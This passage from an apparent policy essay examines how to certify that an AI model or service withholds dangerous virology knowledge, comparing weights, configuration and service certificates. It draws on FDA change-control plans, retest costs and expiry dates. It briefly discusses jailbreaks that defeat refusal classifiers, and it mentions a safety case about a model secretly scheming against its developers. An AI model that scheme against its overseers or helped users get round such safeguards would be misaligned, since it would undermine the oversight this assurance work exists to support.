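Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, an AI's safety can't be assessed from the model alone, because whether a use is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, can be an ordinary email about an urgent deadline with a link to a malicious page, which the attacker never needs to show the model. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too.

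They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Information about making pathogens is already on the internet, they argue, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions involved are ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. For a hosted model, one such defence is monitoring, since an analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model that judges a single request.

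The argument favours a service certificate, at least for any claim about safety, but it is weaker against removal than against refusal. To refuse well, a model has to judge who is asking and why, and it lacks that information. A model without the knowledge doesn't have to make that judgment, because it can't help an attacker or the vaccine researcher. Context matters earlier, when the developer decides whether removing the knowledge is worth the loss to researchers.

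Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The molecular structure of the smallpox virus, which Bogen and colleagues consider dangerous in itself, might belong with these exceptions, but the skill of keeping cells alive clearly doesn't. A weights certificate therefore makes more sense for a short list of specific protocols than for a claim that the model is useless to a bioterrorist. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about the internet is also open to challenge, because in Zhang's study novices with AI did far better on computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet.

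Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that testing or aligning models is useless, so the two sides differ mainly over how much a model-level safeguard can achieve. Removing knowledge from the model can help a lot against theft and jailbreaks, but very little when the system can look the knowledge up through search.

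Narayanan and Kapoor think the model-level view has survived partly because it is convenient. If safety were a property of the model, a company would be liable only when its guarantee failed. A certificate covering only the weights would be convenient in the same way. That is a good reason not to attach legal immunity to it, though a regime like the one Fathom promoted might do so.

### The case for certifying the service

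A service certificate covers what people can get from the system, which is what a regulator ultimately cares about. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and replies, and that their scores often fail to predict how a deployed system will behave because safety depends on who uses it and for what. A certifier who tested the whole service would avoid that mistake, but would have few examples to follow. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), audits of AI systems and the organisations that run them are still uncommon.

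A company can earn the certificate by blocking alone. Suppose that a certifier allows at most a 5 per cent chance that the service answers a listed question correctly. Two services apply, and each refuses whatever its classifier flags. One company has removed the knowledge, and its model would be right 4 per cent of the time with no classifier. The other company's model still has the knowledge and would be right 80 per cent of the time. With these invented numbers, users get correct answers at the following rates:

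| Share of dangerous questions the classifier catches | Knowledge removed | Knowledge only blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 16% |
| None, after a jailbreak | 4% | 80% |

Both services pass with the strict classifier, so both would hold the same certificate. If each company then loosened its classifier to the level in the second row, only the first service would still pass, and the certificate's readers would have had no warning of the difference.

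The certificate also becomes less reliable with every update. The sample wording is that no user can obtain the virology until 31 August 2027, with no conditions named, so a reader can't tell when an update has made the test results obsolete. If the certifier had to retest after every change to keep that claim credible, the operator would need to report every change, and the certifier would need a description of the service to compare each change with, so it would be keeping a declared configuration anyway.

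### The case for certifying a configuration

A configuration certificate makes that description part of the claim. The closest published proposal is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which suggests "autonomy certificates" for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An outside body would certify the highest level of independence at which an agent operates, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The developer would submit the agent and a written argument with evidence, and the body would run private tests. A change to any of those four parts could invalidate the certificate. For example, giving the agent a tool that edits a database would create new situations in which it should ask the user for approval. The developer would then repeat the process, more quickly for a minor update.

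Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, formally define such limits as an "operational envelope" with five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties that must always hold, the legal rules it must follow, and how independently it may act. A run of the agent complies only if every step satisfies the first four. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a suspicious transaction but may not approve a loan. A certificate ties one version of the agent to its test results within the envelope, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

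They also describe a fault that a weights certificate would have missed. They ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank in a trial where its decisions had no effect, and it failed to match two customers with a United Nations sanctions list. The cause was a rule in the surrounding software that dropped accent marks from Vietnamese names.

Some parts of an envelope for knowledge removal would be easy to check, such as whether the operator has connected a search tool. It is much harder to check whether an answer stays outside a forbidden subject, a judgement that classifiers already make imperfectly. A precise envelope also doesn't guarantee good tests. Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios from structured descriptions of each industry and its regulations, and reached 48.3 per cent regulatory coverage, against 33.1 per cent for the usual method of inventing customer types. Their advantage over asking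 a language model for scenarios was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

The sample configuration certificate also needs rewriting, because even correcting a typo in the system prompt would invalidate it. A usable version would have to distinguish changes the certifier has considered from those it hasn't.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this problem with medical devices that contain AI. A maker normally needs the agency's permission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining the AI can be such a change. Under *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, which Congress enacted in 2022, a maker doesn't need to file again for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved, provided that the device is safe and effective without the change. A maker therefore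 can't get a weak device approved by promising to improve it later.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, current version August 2025) explains how to write a plan. The first part describes each intended change, the second sets out how the maker will develop, test and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance, and the third weighs the benefits and risks. The agency recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. The maker has to assess any change outside the plan under the ordinary rules. If a planned change fails its test, the maker will probably need to file again before releasing it. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new filing too.

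Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the agency's examples. For software that examines skin lesions, the plan could cover more smartphone models if their cameras met a minimum standard, but not heat imaging or a version for patients to use themselves. Supporting more smartphones lets the same people do the same thing with a different camera, whereas heat imaging changes what the device measures and a patient version changes who relies on it.

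The analogy has limits. A medical device has an intended use, which helps the FDA decide which changes go too far, but people use a general assistant for almost anything. Device tests mostly check whether a device works for people who want it to work, while a knowledge certificate has to hold up against people trying to defeat it. A device maker that departs from its plan can face seizure of its products or a court injunction. A voluntary AI certificate would need its own penalty for departing from the plan, because otherwise little would hold the developer to it.

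### One service over a year

Suppose the certifier issues all three sample certificates to the Example Assistant in January. The service has no tools, a short context window and little reasoning. Its classifier sends flagged questions to a fallback model that has its own weights certificate. The certifier tested the main model's weights with the classifiers off, at the precision users get, with and without a system prompt.

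The original configuration certificate would end with the first change, so this version adds a change plan, Annex C. The plan allows only a new system prompt, more reasoning, a longer context window, a retrained classifier and a fixed library of documents, and each must first meet the pass mark on a test.

In the table, "stands" means nobody needs to do anything. "Retest" means the certificate is suspended until the service passes new tests, and "lapses" means the operator has to apply again. Each row assumes that nothing else has changed.

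| Change | Weights certificate | Configuration certificate | Service certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: web search | Stands. The pages aren't in the weights | Lapses. Annex C allows no live source | Lapses. Users can probably reach some listed virology |
| March: private document store | Stands. The documents aren't in the weights | Retest, with open-book questions on the stored documents | Retest, from an account that can read the store |
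| April: code tool | Stands. The tool runs outside the model | Lapses. Annex C doesn't include it | Retest. The model may work out answers it couldn't reach before |
| May: higher reasoning setting | Retest. It may expose knowledge the January tests missed | Retest, at the new setting | Retest, at the new setting |
| June: longer context window | Stands. Users supply the extra text | Retest, with whole papers in the input | Retest. The model may explain papers that users couldn't follow |
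| August: new system prompt | Stands. The January tests included runs without one | Retest, briefly | Retest, briefly |
| September: looser classifier | Stands. The January tests ran without it | Retest. Lapses if it misses more dangerous questions than Annex C allows | Retest. Blocking may be all that made the claim true |
| November: different fallback model | Stands, but doesn't cover the new model | Lapses. Annex C doesn't include it | Retest. A new model answers the flagged questions |

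The verdicts on the configuration follow from Annex C, although deciding what to put in Annex C took judgement. All the verdicts on the service are judgements, because the sample certificate has no rule about changes. The verdicts on the weights in May, June and August are also judgements, because they depend on how thorough the January tests were. Another certifier could reasonably decide that a much longer context window gives users new ways to draw out suppressed knowledge, and so retest the weights in June as well.

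The May retest of the weights checks whether the January evidence was good enough. A certifier could have avoided it by testing in January both with reasoning off and at the highest reasoning setting. The weights certificate would then have remained valid through all eight changes. But by December the assistant could search the web, run programs and read whole papers, and its classifier was looser, so a user would learn very little about the service from the certificate, even though it would still be true.

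The April verdicts assume that the code tool has no internet connection. If programs written by the model can download files, the operator has in effect added web search, and the service certificate should lapse as it did in February.

### A certificate in two parts

A two-part certificate for the same assistant might read:

> **Part 1 covers the weights.** The weights file with fingerprint 7c1e-a90f, run at 16-bit precision, did no better on the virology questions in Annex A than the comparison models in Annex D. This part has no expiry date and does not cover any service that uses the file. **Part 2 covers the configuration.** In tests completed on 15 January, users of the service declared in Annex B, which runs this file, obtained no more Annex A knowledge than the limit in Annex D allows. The operator may make the changes in Annex C after the service passes the tests listed there. Any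 other change ends this part, which otherwise expires on 30 June.

Part 1 refers to test results because no test can establish that a model lacks the knowledge. Ideally, the comparison models would never have trained on the material. If the developer made the model being certified by filtering the material out of its training data, the certifier could compare it with another filtered model or a measured guessing rate.

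Part 2 depends on Part 1, but not the other way around. If the operator adds web search, Part 2 ends but Part 1 remains valid. If a researcher extracts the virology knowledge from the weights, the certifier should withdraw Part 1 and suspend Part 2 until it has checked whether the rest of the service can keep that knowledge from users. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes layered guarantees of this type, each of which holds only if its assumptions do. Its example is a robot that can physically travel down a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed to at certain hours. If it does so during those hours, every guarantee that assumed it would stay within its limits is void.

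The two parts also show who is responsible for what. A developer who publishes weights can get Part 1 alone, and an operator who builds a service on them applies for Part 2. A company that blocks the knowledge without removing it can get only Part 2, so readers can see that the service depends on its filters. That would have distinguished the two services in the earlier example, which looked identical under a service certificate alone.

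*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this sort of division in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argues that splitting a safety case into components, such as a separate case for the first stage of training, weakens it, because the stages of development affect one another and a safety case is meant to judge the whole. The paper also objects to treating safety as something a developer establishes once, before release, whereas engineers in other fields keep checking throughout a system's life.

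Part 2 requires tests of the complete service, with every component running. The criticism would be decisive if the certifier instead added up separate results for the weights, the classifier and the prompt. *AI Safety* (2026) supports testing the whole service even when the model already has its own assurance, because a model and the safeguards around it may together become a new system that needs assurance as a whole. The expiry date and the change plan also keep the certifier involved after release. A company could still advertise Part 1 as if it covered the service, so the rules should allow a hosted service to display Part 1 only beside a current Part 2.

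### The cost of frequent retests

The example year has five planned retests, three lapses and at least one renewal. If Annex A has 500 questions and the certifier wants to rule out a 1 per cent leak rate for each, a test needs 299 answers without a leak per question, as calculated earlier, or 149,500 in all. At 1,000 tokens an answer and a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the answers cost about $1,500.

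Expert checking costs more. If an automated judge flags 1 per cent of the answers for an expert to check, and each check takes five minutes, the expert works for about 125 hours. Five such retests a year would take more than 600 hours, not counting any attempts to jailbreak the service. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might not.

The certifier can reduce the work by testing only what a change affects and leaving the full set of tests for the renewal. For example, it can test a new document library with open-book questions and a retrained classifier with dangerous requests. However, partial tests may miss changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The operator can also release changes together, say once a quarter, but this may delay urgent repairs. An exception for stricter classifiers would avoid that delay, but it would be safe only if the service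 refuses flagged questions or the fallback model has a Part 1 certificate for the same knowledge. Otherwise, a stricter classifier could send more questions to a model that knows the answers.

Optional features make certification more expensive than updates do. Eight successive updates produce nine versions of the service, including the original, but eight features that each customer can switch on or off produce 2^8, or 256. Testing with every feature on may miss the worst case, since one model that Yoon and colleagues tested leaked more with its reasoning off. An operator who wants Part 2 at a reasonable price may have to offer only a few fixed packages of features.

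### Vague declarations

An operator could avoid retests, even without intending to deceive, by declaring so little that no change counts. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. The case also covered "internal deployment" without fully explaining which teams would use the model or for what.

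The simplest remedy is for the certifier to test the riskiest service that the wording allows. If Annex B permits "a search tool", the certifier uses the most powerful one available, and if it permits "appropriate safety filters", the certifier uses weak ones. An operator would then have a reason to be specific, because each vague phrase would make the tests harder to pass. Two reviewers could also separately read the declaration and a list of possible changes, and decide which changes would end the certificate. If they disagreed, the operator would have to rewrite the declaration.

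Even a precise plan can let the service get worse over several updates. Suppose Annex C lets each new classifier miss up to one percentage point more dangerous questions than the last. After five updates, the service could miss up to five points more than the version the certifier approved. The certifier should therefore compare each new version with the approved January version. US medical device law has a similar safeguard. A maker seeking clearance by comparing its device with an existing one must use the existing device as the FDA authorised it, before any changes under that device's plan.

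### A web that changes by itself

Even if an operator follows the declaration exactly, the service can change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update outside the operator's control, so nobody can assume that the approved configuration will stay the same. Contracts can solve this problem for a model by requiring notice of updates or a dated version, but not for web search, because anyone can post a laboratory protocol at any time.

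An expiry date limits the problem. Suppose that each month there is a 2 per cent chance of an outside change that makes the claim false. The chance that it has become false after m months is

1 − 0.98^m

which is about 11 per cent after six months and 22 per cent after a year. A regulator willing to accept a 10 per cent chance would need the certificate to expire after about five months. The 2 per cent is invented, but a certifier could replace it with the share of renewals that fail because of something outside the operator's control. Until there is such a record, six months is a reasonable starting point. It is also how often the EU's Code expects developers to update reports on their most capable models.

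The service can also detect when it is operating outside the conditions it was approved for. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars to describe the conditions in which a system is meant to work. It calls for an agent to recognise when a request or resource falls outside that domain, and to stop, refuse or pass the matter to someone else. A search-enabled assistant could have a classifier that reads each page before the model does and discards pages on the listed virology. The certifier would test that classifier with newly written pages, since the risk comes from pages published after January.

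Even so, a certifier probably shouldn't approve a claim that users can't obtain the listed knowledge from a service with unrestricted live search. It could approve that claim for a service that searches only a list of named sites or a dated copy of the web. For unrestricted search, it could at most approve a comparison, such as that users learn no more dangerous virology from the service than from an ordinary search engine. Hong and colleagues attempted a similar comparison in a laboratory trial, but the result was too uncertain to support a certificate.
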